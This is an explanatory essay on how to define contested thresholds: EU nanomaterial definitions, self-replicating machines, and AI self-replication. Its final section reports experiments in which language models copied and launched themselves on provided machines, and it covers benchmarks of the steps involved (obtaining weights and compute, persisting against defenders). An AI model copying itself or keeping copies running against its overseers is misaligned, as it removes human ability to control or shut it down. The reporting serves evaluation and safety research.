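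The text the Commission adopted in October 2011 was much narrower. It left out internal structures, so chips, which Mihail Roco counted in the nanotechnology market, are not nanomaterials in the EU. It also raised the particle threshold to 50%. The Commission explained that there was no clear scientific value below which a material stops behaving like a nanomaterial. But so many powders would count as nanomaterials at 0.15% that regulators could not have targeted their rules. The Commission conceded that even a few small particles might justify an assessment, but thought it "misleading" to call the whole material a nanomaterial because of them. For such cases it allowed individual laws to set a threshold from 1% to 50% if there were concerns about the environment, health, safety or competitiveness.

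Nanowerk's *"Nanomaterial" definition too narrow says European Environmental Bureau* (2011) reports that the bureau, a federation of environmental groups, complained that nobody had explained why the original 1% threshold was raised to 50%, and blamed industry lobbying. ANEC, which represents consumers in the setting of standards, also thought the Commission had given way to industry. In Nanowerk's *More criticism of EU's nanomaterial definition from ANEC* (2011), its secretary-general, Stephen Russell, welcomed the permission to go below 50% but doubted that anyone could use it, because officials would have to show that a product was unsafe at a given concentration, which is very hard to do for products that have escaped nano-specific testing.

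The Commission had a good reason for going above 0.15%, but that reason doesn't explain why it chose 50% instead of 5% or 10%. The European Commission's *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) gives a fuller explanation, based on naming. People usually name a material after whatever makes up most of it, so a powder should be called a nanomaterial when most of its particles are nanoparticles. The Commission admitted that there was "no compelling scientific evidence that would steer towards a particular threshold", and called 50% "a convention" but "not arbitrary".

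A majority threshold is sensible for deciding what to call a material. It is less obviously right for deciding which materials to examine more closely, and in EU law the name helps determine that too. The European Trade Union Confederation proposed separating the two questions. Under its proposal, a nanomaterial would need at least 80% of its particles in the size range, a stricter test than the Commission's, but materials with between 10% and 80% would have their own category, as mixtures of the nano and ordinary forms.

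### Counting particles or weighing them

All these thresholds are shares of the number of particles. Laboratories more often measure mass, and the two can be wildly different because a sphere's mass grows with the cube of its width. Suppose a factory mixes spheres 50 nanometres across with spheres 1,000 nanometres across, made of the same stuff. The large spheres are 20 times as wide, so each weighs as much as 20³ = 8,000 small ones. If a fraction *w* of the total mass is in small spheres, then the number of small spheres for every large one is

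8,000 × *w*/(1 − *w*)

If small spheres make up 1% of the mass, there are about 81 of them for each large one, and about 99% of the particles are small. If they make up 0.01% of the mass, there are about 0.8 for each large one, and about 44% of the particles are small.

| Mass in small spheres | Per tonne of powder | Share of particles that are small | Nano at 0.15%? | Nano at 1%? | Nano at 50%? |
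|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 kg | 99% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.01% | 100 g | 44% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.0001% | 1 g | 0.8% | Yes | No | No |
| 0.00001% | 0.1 g | 0.08% | No | No | No |

For this mixture, the 1% rule applies from about 1.3 grams of small spheres per tonne, and the 50% rule from about 125 grams. So even the 50% rule covers a powder that is almost 99.99% ordinary by weight.

Many companies wanted the law to use mass instead, and some trade associations, including the American Chemistry Council, favoured a threshold of 10% by weight. Under that threshold, a powder of this mixture with 9% of its mass in small spheres would fall outside the definition, although 99.9% of its particles are small. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2017 reporting rule exempts anything with less than 1% by weight in the size range, or less than 10 kilograms per tonne. Moving from 50% by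 number to 1% by weight would raise the permitted amount of small spheres about 80-fold. Raising the threshold from 1% to 50% by number increased that amount about 99-fold, so for a powder like this one the choice between number and weight matters roughly as much as the percentage. ANEC welcomed the count by number despite its complaints.

Industry favored mass partly for practical reasons. Most instruments measure it directly, and converting the results into numbers of particles introduces large errors, especially when the sizes vary a lot. Companies also pointed out that ordinary pigments and fillers contain unintended fine dust. This dust may account for most of the particles but almost none of the weight, so a definition based on particle numbers could classify a pigment that has been sold unchanged for decades as a nanomaterial.

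The Commission replied that under a mass rule a few large grains could mask a great many small ones, since a single particle one millimetre across weighs as much as a trillion particles of 100 nanometres. It admitted that harm sometimes depends on the particles' surface area or mass rather than their number, but it chose number as the most cautious measure. This is a fair defence of a screening test, but it fits less well with the argument about naming things after their main component, since small spheres make up only about an eightieth of 1% of the weight of the powder that just passes at 50%. The Commission itself said that counting by number took the naming convention to its limit.

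### The 2022 revision

The Commission had promised to review the threshold by the end of 2014, but the review took until 2022. The most disputed change was the removal of the permission to set a threshold below 50%. In a 2021 consultation, 71% of respondents supported the removal, though 74 of the 137 responses came from industry and only eight from non-governmental organisations, most of which were strongly opposed. Public research organisations also backed the change.

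Several of the Commission's reasons were administrative. No EU law had used the permission, though a French decree setting up a national register of nanomaterials included it. If one law did use it, the same powder could be a nanomaterial under that law and not under another, which the common definition was meant to prevent. Laboratories would also find a single threshold easier to work with. Opponents answered that REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, had required extra information about nanomaterials only since January 2020, too recently to conclude that nobody would need a lower threshold.

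The European Commission also argued that regulators can deal with a worrying material without calling it a nanomaterial. For example, the European Food Safety Authority has guidance on ordinary food ingredients that contain some small particles, with a threshold of 10%. But this works because the authority asks every applicant to check for them. Where regulators act only once they have a concern, Russell's difficulty remains, because the tests that would raise the concern haven't been done.

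It is debatable whether removing the permission moved the goalposts. The reason given, consistency between laws, was already a declared aim in 2011, so everyone could have accepted it at the start. But the Commission says it included the permission as a safeguard, to ease worries about how little people knew at the time, and the groups with those worries fought hardest to keep it. Removing it is easier to justify if knowledge has improved since, and the Commission did say that its review found no sign that a lower general threshold was needed.

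Three other changes altered which materials count:

- The particles must be *solid*. Droplets, bubbles and micelles (tiny clusters of molecules, found for example in mayonnaise) change size constantly, so nobody could apply a size test to them. Some respondents objected that soft particles designed as carriers can affect the body much as solid ones do.
- The material must *consist of* particles, where the 2011 text had "containing". The earlier wording had led some readers to think that a little nanomaterial in a mixture made the whole mixture one. The translations did not even agree, since the French and German versions used words for "contain" and the Dutch and Danish versions used words for "consist of".
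- The list of named carbon materials has gone. In 2011 the Commission had named fullerenes, graphene flakes and single-wall carbon nanotubes as nanomaterials even when they were thinner than 1 nanometre. The 2022 text has a rule for shapes instead, so very thin rods, tubes and plates of any substance count if they are more than 100 nanometres long or wide. It also states that a single molecule is not a particle. A fullerene is a single molecule, so the discovery that won Richard Smalley his Nobel Prize no longer counts on its own.

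The Commission also reversed the role of surface area. Small particles have a lot of surface for their volume. In 2011 a company could use a high surface area to show that a material was a nanomaterial, but could not use a low one to show that it wasn't. Since 2022 a material with less than 6 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre is not a nanomaterial, regardless of its particle count. The Commission first suggested 5, but changed it after respondents asked why it had not used 6, which the NanoDefine research project had verified on a large set of commercial materials.

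In theory, this shortcut can go wrong. The mixture in the table is just over the limit, because 1,000-nanometre spheres have exactly 6 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre and adding any 50-nanometre spheres raises that figure. If the large spheres are 2,000 nanometres across and 1% of the mass is in small ones, 99.8% of the particles are small, but the surface area is only about 4.2 square metres per cubic centimetre. The powder is therefore not a nanomaterial under the definition. The Commission had rejected an exclusion based on mass because a few large particles could take a material out of the definition, and the surface test has the same weakness in principle. NanoDefine's results suggest that such mixtures are rare among products on sale.

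### What the label triggers

Neither Recommendation is binding, so a company whose powder meets the definition has new duties only under laws that adopt the wording. REACH requires manufacturers to supply additional information about the nano forms of a substance. The EU's laws on biocides (products such as disinfectants) and medical devices also adopted the core of the 2011 definition, including the 50% threshold. The label is meant to ensure that risk assessors use the right methods, and it does not mean that a material is dangerous.

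Existing laws do not change when the Commission revises a recommendation. In June 2025 the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, noted that REACH and several other laws still used the 2011 definition. Removing the permission to use a lower threshold made no practical difference to these laws, which had always applied a fixed 50%. They still include the old list of carbon materials, so a fullerene can be a nanomaterial under REACH but not under the Commission's current definition.

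### Why cosmetics kept their own definition

The EU's cosmetics law, adopted in 2009, two years before the first Recommendation, defines a nanomaterial as an insoluble or "biopersistent" (slow to break down in the body) material that is intentionally manufactured and has an external dimension or an internal structure between 1 and 100 nanometres. A natural clay in a face mask might be a nanomaterial under the general definition but not under this one, because it isn't manufactured. The cosmetics law also sets no minimum share of small particles. The mixture with 44% small spheres fails the general definition, but its status in a face cream would depend on how officials interpret the law.

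The Commission intended to align the cosmetics definition with the general one, and the 2009 law allowed for this. Officials began to work out how, but when the review of the general definition started in 2014, they decided to wait for its result, which took another eight years. Changes to food law, which also had an earlier definition, were delayed as well. The definitions thus seem to differ more because of timing than because anyone decided that cosmetics need their own, although a test of whether particles dissolve does suit products that people rub into their skin.

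The more recent argument has been about the rule that companies must notify the Commission six months before putting a cosmetic that contains a nanomaterial on sale. In July 2025 the Commission proposed to drop this separate notification, as part of a package to simplify the rules on chemicals. National governments wanted to keep it, and the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) restored notification before sale but without the six-month wait. In April 2026 two parliamentary committees took the same position. The European Parliament's *Simplification of certain requirements and procedures for chemical products* (2026) adds that companies would have to identify the nanomaterial and give its particle size and physical and chemical properties.

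Negotiators for the Council and the Parliament reached a provisional deal in mid-June 2026. It keeps the notification but shortens the waiting period, according to Personal Care Insights' *EU reaches landmark Omnibus VI deal*. Officials will have less time to ask questions before a product goes on sale, but they will still know which products contain nanomaterials, which they might not have under the Commission's original proposal. Both institutions had yet to approve the deal formally, and the EU Chemicals Platform's *Co-legislators agreement to simplify chemical labelling, cosmetics and fertiliser rules* (2026) still described it as provisional on 30 July.

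## Self-replicating machines: what counts as a copy

Engineers who study self-replicating machines disagree about how much of itself a machine must make before its product counts as a copy. Forecasters care because copies can make copies. If a factory builds one more like itself every year, and each new factory does the same, there are more than a thousand after ten years. People have therefore treated the first self-replicating machine as a milestone on the way to either enormous wealth or disaster. Nobody has yet built a machine that copies itself from raw materials without help. Several teams have nonetheless announced self-replicating machines, and whether they were right depends on what a machine may receive ready-made.

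### Von Neumann's scheme

The mathematician John von Neumann set out the logic of a self-copying machine in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He began with the puzzle of how a machine could make another as complicated as itself. Plants and animals have offspring as complicated as themselves, and their descendants have become more complicated over the course of evolution. But a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, which suggests that each generation of machines must be simpler than the last.

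His imaginary machine floats among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches and "muscles" that contract. It consists of three units and a set of instructions:

- The *constructor* builds any machine from a description of it, and uses up the description as it works.
- The *copier* takes a description and turns it into two identical ones.
- The *controller* switches the other two on in the right order.
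- The *description* is a chain of parts that encodes, step by step, how to build a machine.

First the controller has the copier duplicate the description. Then it has the constructor build the machine, which uses up one of the copies. Finally it attaches the other copy to the new machine and detaches them both from the parent. If the description is of the constructor, copier and controller themselves, the product is a second machine with its own instructions. The parent then has no description left and can't repeat the process. If the copier makes three copies instead of two, parent and offspring each keep one, and the population can grow.

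Von Neumann's machine uses its description in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The description therefore only has to cover the three units, not itself. This answered sceptics who argued that no such machine could exist because it would have to contain a description of itself, including a description of that description, and so on for ever. Cells use their DNA in the same two ways, which biologists worked out in the years after the lectures.

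A growing crystal also makes more of itself, but it isn't generally called self-reproducing. Von Neumann excluded it by requiring that a self-reproducing thing also be able to pass on a random change. Suppose the description includes a fourth unit that does some unrelated job. If an accident alters that part of the description, the offspring has a different fourth unit and passes the alteration on. An accident in the part that covers the other three units usually leaves the offspring sterile. A salt crystal has no description apart from its own structure, and a change such as a foreign atom trapped in one layer isn't normally repeated in the next.

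This condition doesn't settle how much the machine may be given. Von Neumann warned that anyone who chooses parts that are too large will "lose the problem at the moment of defining it". NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes a robot that is complete except for a fuse, so another robot of the same kind can "reproduce" just by pushing the fuse in. If the parts are too small, the designer gets lost in atomic physics. Von Neumann thought the choice was a matter of common sense and that no rigorous rule could settle it.

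Arthur Burks, who edited von Neumann's lectures, ran into the same problem in 1970. The slide deck *von Neumann and Complexity* describes his example, a grid in which any cell next to a switched-on cell switches on too. Each switched-on cell copies itself into its neighbours without really constructing anything. Burks wanted to exclude such cases by requiring a minimum level of complexity. Von Neumann had guessed that, with a dozen or two kinds of simple part, a machine would need millions of parts to build others as complicated as itself, but he admitted that he had no good estimate.

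Von Neumann also wanted his machine to do more than most definitions of replication require. *From Idea to Reality*, a book chapter on the machines of that period, distinguishes replicators that only copy themselves, replicators that can evolve, and "maker-replicators" that can also build other things. Von Neumann wanted all of these abilities because he hoped to get machines that could solve hard scientific problems. But a critic quoted by Freitas and Merkle called a machine that can build anything "absurdly overkill" for somebody who only wants a copy, and a definition that required this ability would probably exclude bacteria.

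### A factory on the Moon

In 1979 Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, told an audience in San Francisco that 100 tons of self-copying machinery on the Moon could grow within 20 years into an industry able to make 20 billion pounds of aluminium a year. He thought the technology already existed and that developing it would take "a decade or so". He described the machine loosely, allowing for "minimal human intervention" and for it to be only "nearly" self-replicating.

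A NASA workshop that summer had shown why copying was attractive. According to Freitas and Merkle, its members imagined making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of equipment. This would take 6,000 years if the equipment only made solar cells, but less than 20 if it copied itself first. Doing 6,000 years of work in one year takes 6,000 factories, and if the number of factories doubled every year, one factory would become more than 6,000 in 13 years.

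NASA held a ten-week study of automation in the summer of 1980, but its leaders meant to avoid the controversial subject of full self-replication. Frosch came in the third week and insisted that they include it, and four participants formed a separate team. They proposed a 100-ton "seed" factory that would run on lunar soil and sunlight, and suggested reaching it in three stages. In the first, a computer with robot arms would assemble another computer and set of arms from ready-made modules such as circuit boards and arm joints. In the second, it would start from smaller parts such as chips, motors and gears. In the third, the arms would also build the machines that make those parts. Von Neumann had left the size of the parts to common sense, but the team used it to define milestones in advance. NASA changed leadership in 1981 and never funded the plan.

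The team also described how close such a factory was to copying itself by its closure, the share of its own needs that it could supply. Matter closure is about whether the factory can make all its parts and materials, energy closure about whether it can power the work, and information closure about whether it can direct the work without outside control. The things it can't make are called "vitamins", because people can't make their own vitamin C and have to get it from food.

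It is hard to design a factory that makes all its own parts, because each machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose the first design needs 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind adds an average of 0.5 new kinds to the list. The list grows by 500, then 250, then 125, and ends up at 2,000. If the average is 0.9, it ends up at 10,000. If the average is one or more, the list never stops growing and the factory can't make all its own parts.

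The effect of closure on the number of copies follows a similar formula. Suppose that each machine weighs one tonne and that a rocket delivers 10 tonnes of the parts that the machines can't make. If *c* is the closure, measured as a share of the machine's mass, each copy uses up 1 − *c* tonnes of the delivery, and the number of copies is

10/(1 − *c*)

| Closure | Imported parts in each copy | Copies from 10 tonnes of imports |
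|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 tonne | 10 |
| 50% | 500 kg | 20 |
| 90% | 100 kg | 100 |
| 99% | 10 kg | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 kg | 10,000 |
| 100% | None | No limit from imports |

Raising closure from 0% to 90% adds 90 copies, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 900. The limit disappears only at 100%, when the machines can keep making copies until they run short of raw material, energy or space. Below 100%, working faster doesn't raise the limit, so machines with 90% closure stop at 100 copies whether each one takes a day or a year to make. If a rocket brings another 10 tonnes every year, they can add 100 copies a year. This growth is steady, without the doubling that made Frosch's lunar industry so attractive.

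The last few per cent of closure can take far more raw material than the rest, so 100% may not always be the best target, despite these figures. The NASA team estimated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of itself. If the factory used the same 84 elements as US industry, full closure would take nearly 3,000 kilograms of soil, because some of them are so rare on the Moon. A design that used only 18 elements would take 45 kilograms. Either factory could reach 90% with between 2 and 14 kilograms.

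Microchips pose a similar problem. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman, who pointed out that 96% closure would cut the freight to the Moon by a factor of 25 (the formula gives the same answer). He also noted that making a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment. Importing the chips is the sensible choice at first, even though a factory that depends on them can't copy itself without deliveries from Earth.

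Engineers still design with closure in mind. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) starts its design for a lunar machine from a list of materials the Moon can supply, and the major components are 3D-printed. Other planners would land equipment that can't replicate and raise its closure over about 20 years, with as little as 12 tonnes sent from Earth. If lunar industry develops this way, self-replication may not arrive on any single day, and most of the economic benefit would come before full closure.

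### What Freitas and Merkle counted

Robert Freitas, who had edited the NASA report, published a book with Ralph Merkle in 2004 that maps 137 dimensions along which replicators can differ, including where their parts, energy and instructions come from. In it, he no longer looked for one line between replicators and everything else.

Freitas and Merkle think the word "self" causes much of the confusion. It can mean that a machine makes copies of its own structure, or that it works without outside help. If the second sense required full closure, humans would not qualify, because they can't make their own vitamin C. So Freitas and Merkle use "replication" and "self-replication" interchangeably and tell readers who want a stricter meaning to pick it from the map.

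Freitas and Merkle's category of self-replicating machines is very wide. They follow Friedman in treating all the factories in the United States as proof that a manufacturing system can reach full closure, since the factories must have come from somewhere. One objection is that this system includes people, whom factories don't make. Freitas and Merkle reply that medicine might one day end ageing, so a fixed population of workers could keep the factories running for ever. This is a weak reply, because those workers would still supply labour that the factories can't make. They also reply that a system that produces all of its own structure is self-replicating whether people or computers control it. This is consistent, but it is a choice of definition, and it makes self-replication useless as a future milestone because, by that definition, industrial economies passed it long ago.

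Some writers separate replication, which aims at an exact copy, from reproduction, which allows errors that offspring can inherit. By that usage, von Neumann's condition about inherited changes tests for reproduction, and a crystal might still qualify as a replicator. The biochemist Gerald Joyce disagreed with the distinction and told them that most biochemists would speak of error-free and error-prone self-replication instead.

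### A printer that prints printer parts

Early machines that copied themselves mostly did so by assembling large parts. In 2003 a robot assembled a replica of itself from a few prepared modules in 135 seconds. In 2005 a stack of motorised cubes built another stack from cubes that people fed it. These machines are closer to the robot with the missing fuse than to a factory, though they did their own assembly.

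RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath began developing in 2004, makes parts and leaves the assembly to people. In *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper*, Bowyer (2006) wrote that RepRap, if successful, would be a universal constructor in von Neumann's sense. The first copy was working in 2008. At 14:00 on 29 May, after about 20 minutes of printing, it finished its first part, a belt tensioner for itself.

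*RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) reports that the printer made 48% of its parts, not counting nuts, bolts and washers. Those fasteners make up 73% of all the parts, and counting them cuts the printer's share to 13%. The parent printer made all of its child's plastic parts except a tensioner. The electronics, motors, metal rods and fasteners came from shops. People assembled the child and adjusted it with callipers, which is why accuracy didn't decline from parent to child.

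Jones and colleagues, who include Bowyer, call the result "assisted" self-replication. They set a low bar for the term, requiring only that the machine have at least one, but not all, of the systems it would need to copy itself alone. Two years earlier, in his doctoral thesis, *Towards a self-manufacturing rapid prototyping machine*, Edward Sells had written that the printer would qualify as an assisted self-replicating machine once it made 94% of its parts. Sells also co-authored the 2011 paper, which applied the label at 48%. A reader who saw only the label would think the machine had improved, when the definition had become easier to meet. The paper does give both percentages.

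RepRap's designers cared little about closure, the ability of a machine to copy itself without outside help, because almost every living thing depends on other species. Red clover, for example, cannot reproduce without bees. They designed their printer to depend on people in a similar way. Owners would assemble new printers, and in return the printer would make them useful things. This is a good reason to design the machine this way on Earth, where people can buy the parts it cannot make, such as motors. It is a weaker reason to call the printer self-replicating, because people also build more of any gadget they like. RepRap differs from other popular gadgets in that it makes some of the parts for its copies.

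Jones and colleagues estimated that the four printers of early 2008 had become about 4,500 machines two and a half years later. The number had doubled roughly every three months, but they couldn't tell how many of the machines were copies and how many were related printers that companies had made by ordinary means. The growth is therefore better evidence of demand than of replication. The project's website described RepRap as "humanity's first general-purpose self-replicating manufacturing machine". Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), an affectionate retrospective by an owner of one of the printers, qualified that claim with "Well, kinda." The project's website later put the self-made share at 70%.

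### Frog cells and minimal cells

In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues took stem cells from frog embryos and let them form clusters of about 3,000 cells, often called xenobots. The clusters grow tiny beating hairs and swim. The team put 12 of them in a dish with about 60,000 loose frog stem cells. The swimming clusters pushed some of the loose cells into piles, and over five days the larger piles turned into new swimming clusters. In dishes without parent clusters, no new clusters formed.

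The researchers supplied every cell in the offspring and moved each generation to a fresh dish with more loose cells. The clusters completed one round of copying in four of five trials and two rounds in the fifth. Each generation was smaller than the one before, until the piles were too small to swim. An evolutionary algorithm then tested shapes in a simulation and found that C-shaped parents should do better. When the team cut clusters into that shape by hand, copying lasted for up to four rounds, though the offspring were still spheres.

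Von Neumann's machine doesn't make its own parts either, so being supplied with cells doesn't by itself disqualify the xenobots. The difficulty is that a frog stem cell already contains a complete genome and can stick to its neighbours and grow hairs without instructions from the parent, which only has to push the cells together. Von Neumann said the problem is lost if the parts are like whole living organisms, and frog cells come close to that. The clusters also fail his test of inheritance, because the only improvement anyone made to them, the C shape, disappeared in the next generation.

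Josh Bongard, a co-author of the 2021 paper, told Grow by Ginkgo (2022) that the team had tried to avoid "reproduction" because "replication" was a little less controversial. Pioneer Works still questioned that word in its title *These Robots Are Self-Replicating. Or Are They?* Another co-author, Douglas Blackiston, told Nautilus' *The Uncanny Valley of Xenobots* that this was "a really contrived, petri dish system" which nobody would see replicating in the wild. The paper nevertheless raised the prospect of "exponential utility", in which copies do useful work as they spread. In its simulation, C-shaped clusters accidentally closed electrical circuits as they moved. The number of lights they switched on grew with the square of time, which eventually exceeds what any fixed number of robots could do but isn't exponential growth.

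Biologists have come closer to von Neumann's idea with cells that run on designed DNA. In 2016 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States presented a bacterium with 473 genes, fewer than any other cell known to grow by itself in laboratory culture. It divides, copies its DNA and passes on mutations. But the team had put the synthetic DNA into an existing bacterium of a related species, which already had a working membrane and protein-making machinery, and the cells live in a rich broth that supplies many of the chemicals they need. Hardly anyone disputes that the cells reproduce, but people have argued about whether they are artificial. When the institute announced its first cell with a synthetic genome in 2010, the biologist David Baltimore said that its founder, Craig Venter, had mimicked life and not created it.

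### Grey goo and the factory that stays put

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* raised the danger that tiny machines could turn everything around them into copies of themselves, which became known as "grey goo". Such a machine would need almost complete closure in the open air. It would have to carry its own instructions and get its materials and energy from whatever it landed on, with nobody supplying parts it could not make. None of the machines described so far comes close to this.

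In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", published in June 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need machines that copy themselves independently. A factory can have its tools fixed in place, take in purified chemicals through a pipe and follow instructions from an outside computer. Given the right instructions, it can make the parts of another factory, but it can't move around, feed on leaves or evolve. Adding those abilities would be difficult and would make it worse at manufacturing, so a manufacturer has little reason to try. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wrote that systems without self-replication are simpler and more efficient. He and Phoenix said that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators but that nobody could build one with the tools of the time.

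"Safe Exponential Manufacturing" by Phoenix and Drexler keeps the idea of exponential growth, since factories that can make factories can still double capacity repeatedly. Freitas and Merkle would call that self-replication regardless of who controls it, while Drexler and Phoenix reserve the word for machines that replicate without outside control. The two pairs could agree on every fact about such a factory and still disagree about whether the milestone of self-replication had been reached.

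Molecular manufacturing doesn't require self-copying nanomachines, which matters most to people who had used self-replication as a warning sign. If they were waiting for the first such machine to signal that molecular manufacturing had arrived, the whole industry might develop without it. Those who opposed molecular manufacturing for fear of grey goo would be opposing a technology that doesn't need the dangerous machine. It would make more sense to watch for a machine that can copy itself using materials and energy from its surroundings, which somebody would have to build on purpose.

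Economic forecasters need a different measure, the time a whole production system, including its workers and suppliers, takes to double its capacity. A comparison by Freitas and Merkle suggests how much this could vary. A machine that makes microchips needs about 24 days to produce its own weight in chips. Drexler's proposed molecular arm, which has around four million atoms and would place a million a second, would handle its own weight in about four seconds. That figure is only a calculation, since nobody has built the arm, and placing that many atoms wouldn't produce a working factory. But if anything like it is achievable, growth could be extremely fast even with people in charge throughout.

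Drexler's quarrel with Richard Smalley six months before the 2004 paper probably influenced its timing. Drexler wrote that talk of grey goo had hampered public debate and distracted people from serious questions such as strategic competition between countries. The design was the one he had published in 1992. Dropping self-replication didn't make molecular manufacturing easier, because the factory would still have to build with atomic precision.

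## Self-replication by AI systems

An AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called its *weights*. Any computer can copy a file perfectly with little effort, whereas a factory that copies itself has to make its own parts. The hard part for an AI system is getting a machine to run the copy on and keeping that machine when the owner wants it back. Closure matters here as it does for factories, but the things an AI system has to supply for itself include computing power and a way to pay for it.

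### Five things the word can mean

People use "self-replication" for at least five different achievements, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Meaning | What the AI does | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Puts its own files on another machine | A complete set of the files there |
| Running | Starts the copy, which works without the original | The copy still answers after somebody switches the original off |
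| Paying its way | Gets money and computing power for its copies | Months of accounts in which the copies cover their own costs, with no human sponsor |
| Persisting | Replaces copies at least as fast as people remove them | A steady or rising count of copies while skilled defenders try to shut them down |
| Self-sufficiency | Runs and rebuilds everything it depends on, from mines to power stations | An economy of AI and robots that could carry on without people |

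Whether a self-replicating AI persists depends on the defenders as much as on the AI. If each copy makes a new one every eight days and survives for ten, it makes 1.25 copies on average, and 100 copies become about 930 after ten generations. If defenders cut the survival time to six days, each copy makes 0.75 copies on average, and the 100 copies fall to about six after ten generations. The AI is equally capable in both cases, so any announcement of this milestone should state whose defences the copies survived.

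Nobody could responsibly release a population of AI systems to find out whether it would persist. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) accept that realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be out of reach for this reason. The lack of a demonstration is therefore weaker evidence against persistence than against the ability to get a copy running, which a laboratory can check in an afternoon.

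### The red line

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on a list of things that AI should never do. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* counted 24 signatories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and a former Chinese vice foreign minister, Fu Ying. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* has a clause on autonomous replication or improvement, under which no AI system should be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...".

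The word "able" makes this a capability milestone, which an AI system could reach without copying itself outside a laboratory. The approval condition is harder to apply, because a researcher who tells a system to copy itself has approved the copying. It seems too generous to conclude that such a system hasn't crossed the line, since a system that can do the whole job without assistance can also do it without permission. The clause as quoted leaves open whether a copy has to run and who may provide the machine, and those two questions caused most of the later disagreement.

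AI companies were adding self-replication to their safety frameworks, in which they promise safeguards once a model reaches certain abilities. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) report in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all placed self-replication at their highest level of risk. OpenAI's wording was "self-replication with minimal human instruction".

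Since then at least two of the companies have changed their frameworks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the US group Palisade Research, notes that "past versions" of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks listed autonomous replication as a capability requiring safeguards, which implies that the current ones don't. Dropping a threshold while models are getting closer to it can look like a way to avoid the safeguards. It would be defensible if another threshold, such as one for AI that speeds up AI research, already triggered the same precautions, because people could have accepted that reason from the start. Whatever the reason, a model could now replicate itself without triggering the safeguards that the older frameworks required.

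### Two tests, two verdicts

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai declared in December 2024 that AI had already crossed the red line. They defined success as a running AI system creating, without human help, a separate system that has the same functions and keeps working afterwards. They tested two freely downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion). Llama succeeded in five of ten attempts and Qwen in nine of ten. With so few attempts, Qwen's true success rate could be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%, but one clear success is enough to show that a system can do something.

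The researchers told the systems to replicate, gave them access to their own files and provided a computer with room for a second copy. In the repeated trials, the copy started up on the same device as the original. Neither system refused. Some failures were rather basic. In one, the system shut down its own model by mistake, and in another, Llama started a dummy program and treated it as its own model.

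In a follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (March 2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested 32 models, of which 11 succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The destination was a separate virtual machine, and the researchers again provided both the machine and the means to log in. One of the 11, which succeeded three times, had about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer.

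The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the steps of self-replication separately. Its RepliBench (2025) has 20 evaluations that cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it and keeping the copy there. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 passed less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025 two models passed more than 60% of the time, but the institute still thought that AI systems were unlikely to replicate in real conditions.

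| | Fudan, December 2024 | RepliBench, results to summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as success | A separate working copy of the whole system | Completing separate, simplified tasks |
| Computing power | Researchers provided it | Some tasks required the AI to obtain it |
| Models | Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B | The strongest models of each period |
| Scores | 5 of 10 and 9 of 10 | From under 5% to over 60% |
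| Verdict | AI has crossed the red line | AI is unlikely to manage it in the real world |

The two verdicts can both be right because they are about different rows of the first table. The Fudan experiments are good evidence that AI systems can start a running copy of themselves when someone gives them the means. RepliBench is evidence about whether they could get and keep those means.

The findings seem to conflict on whether models can get a copy of themselves onto a machine. The institute found that the best models were good at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to get a copy onto a machine and keep it there. Pan and colleagues reported that much weaker models could get a copy onto a machine, probably partly because the Fudan systems had a prepared destination. The Fudan team also blamed other testers' *scaffolding*, the software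 that lets a model plan and issue commands, and argued that companies had failed to draw out what their models could do. The institute concedes that its tests may underestimate the most that models can do.

The tests also differ in what counts as the "self." OpenAI and Google don't release the weights of their flagship models, so a copy of the surrounding software would still depend on the company's servers. In their replication tests, the companies asked the model to install a smaller, freely available one. Pan and colleagues objected that a copy of another model can't be assumed to go on replicating, so they chose downloadable models.

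RepliBench's averages are also hard to turn into a forecast. A model that passes every task 64% of the time would score 64% on 11 tasks, and it could keep retrying until it got through them all, unless a failure exposed it. A model could get the same score by always passing seven tasks and never passing the other four, but it would be stuck if it needed any of those four. The uneven results suggest something closer to the second pattern. As the institute points out, *running* a population requires completing all the stages in sequence, and the model must also do this undetected.

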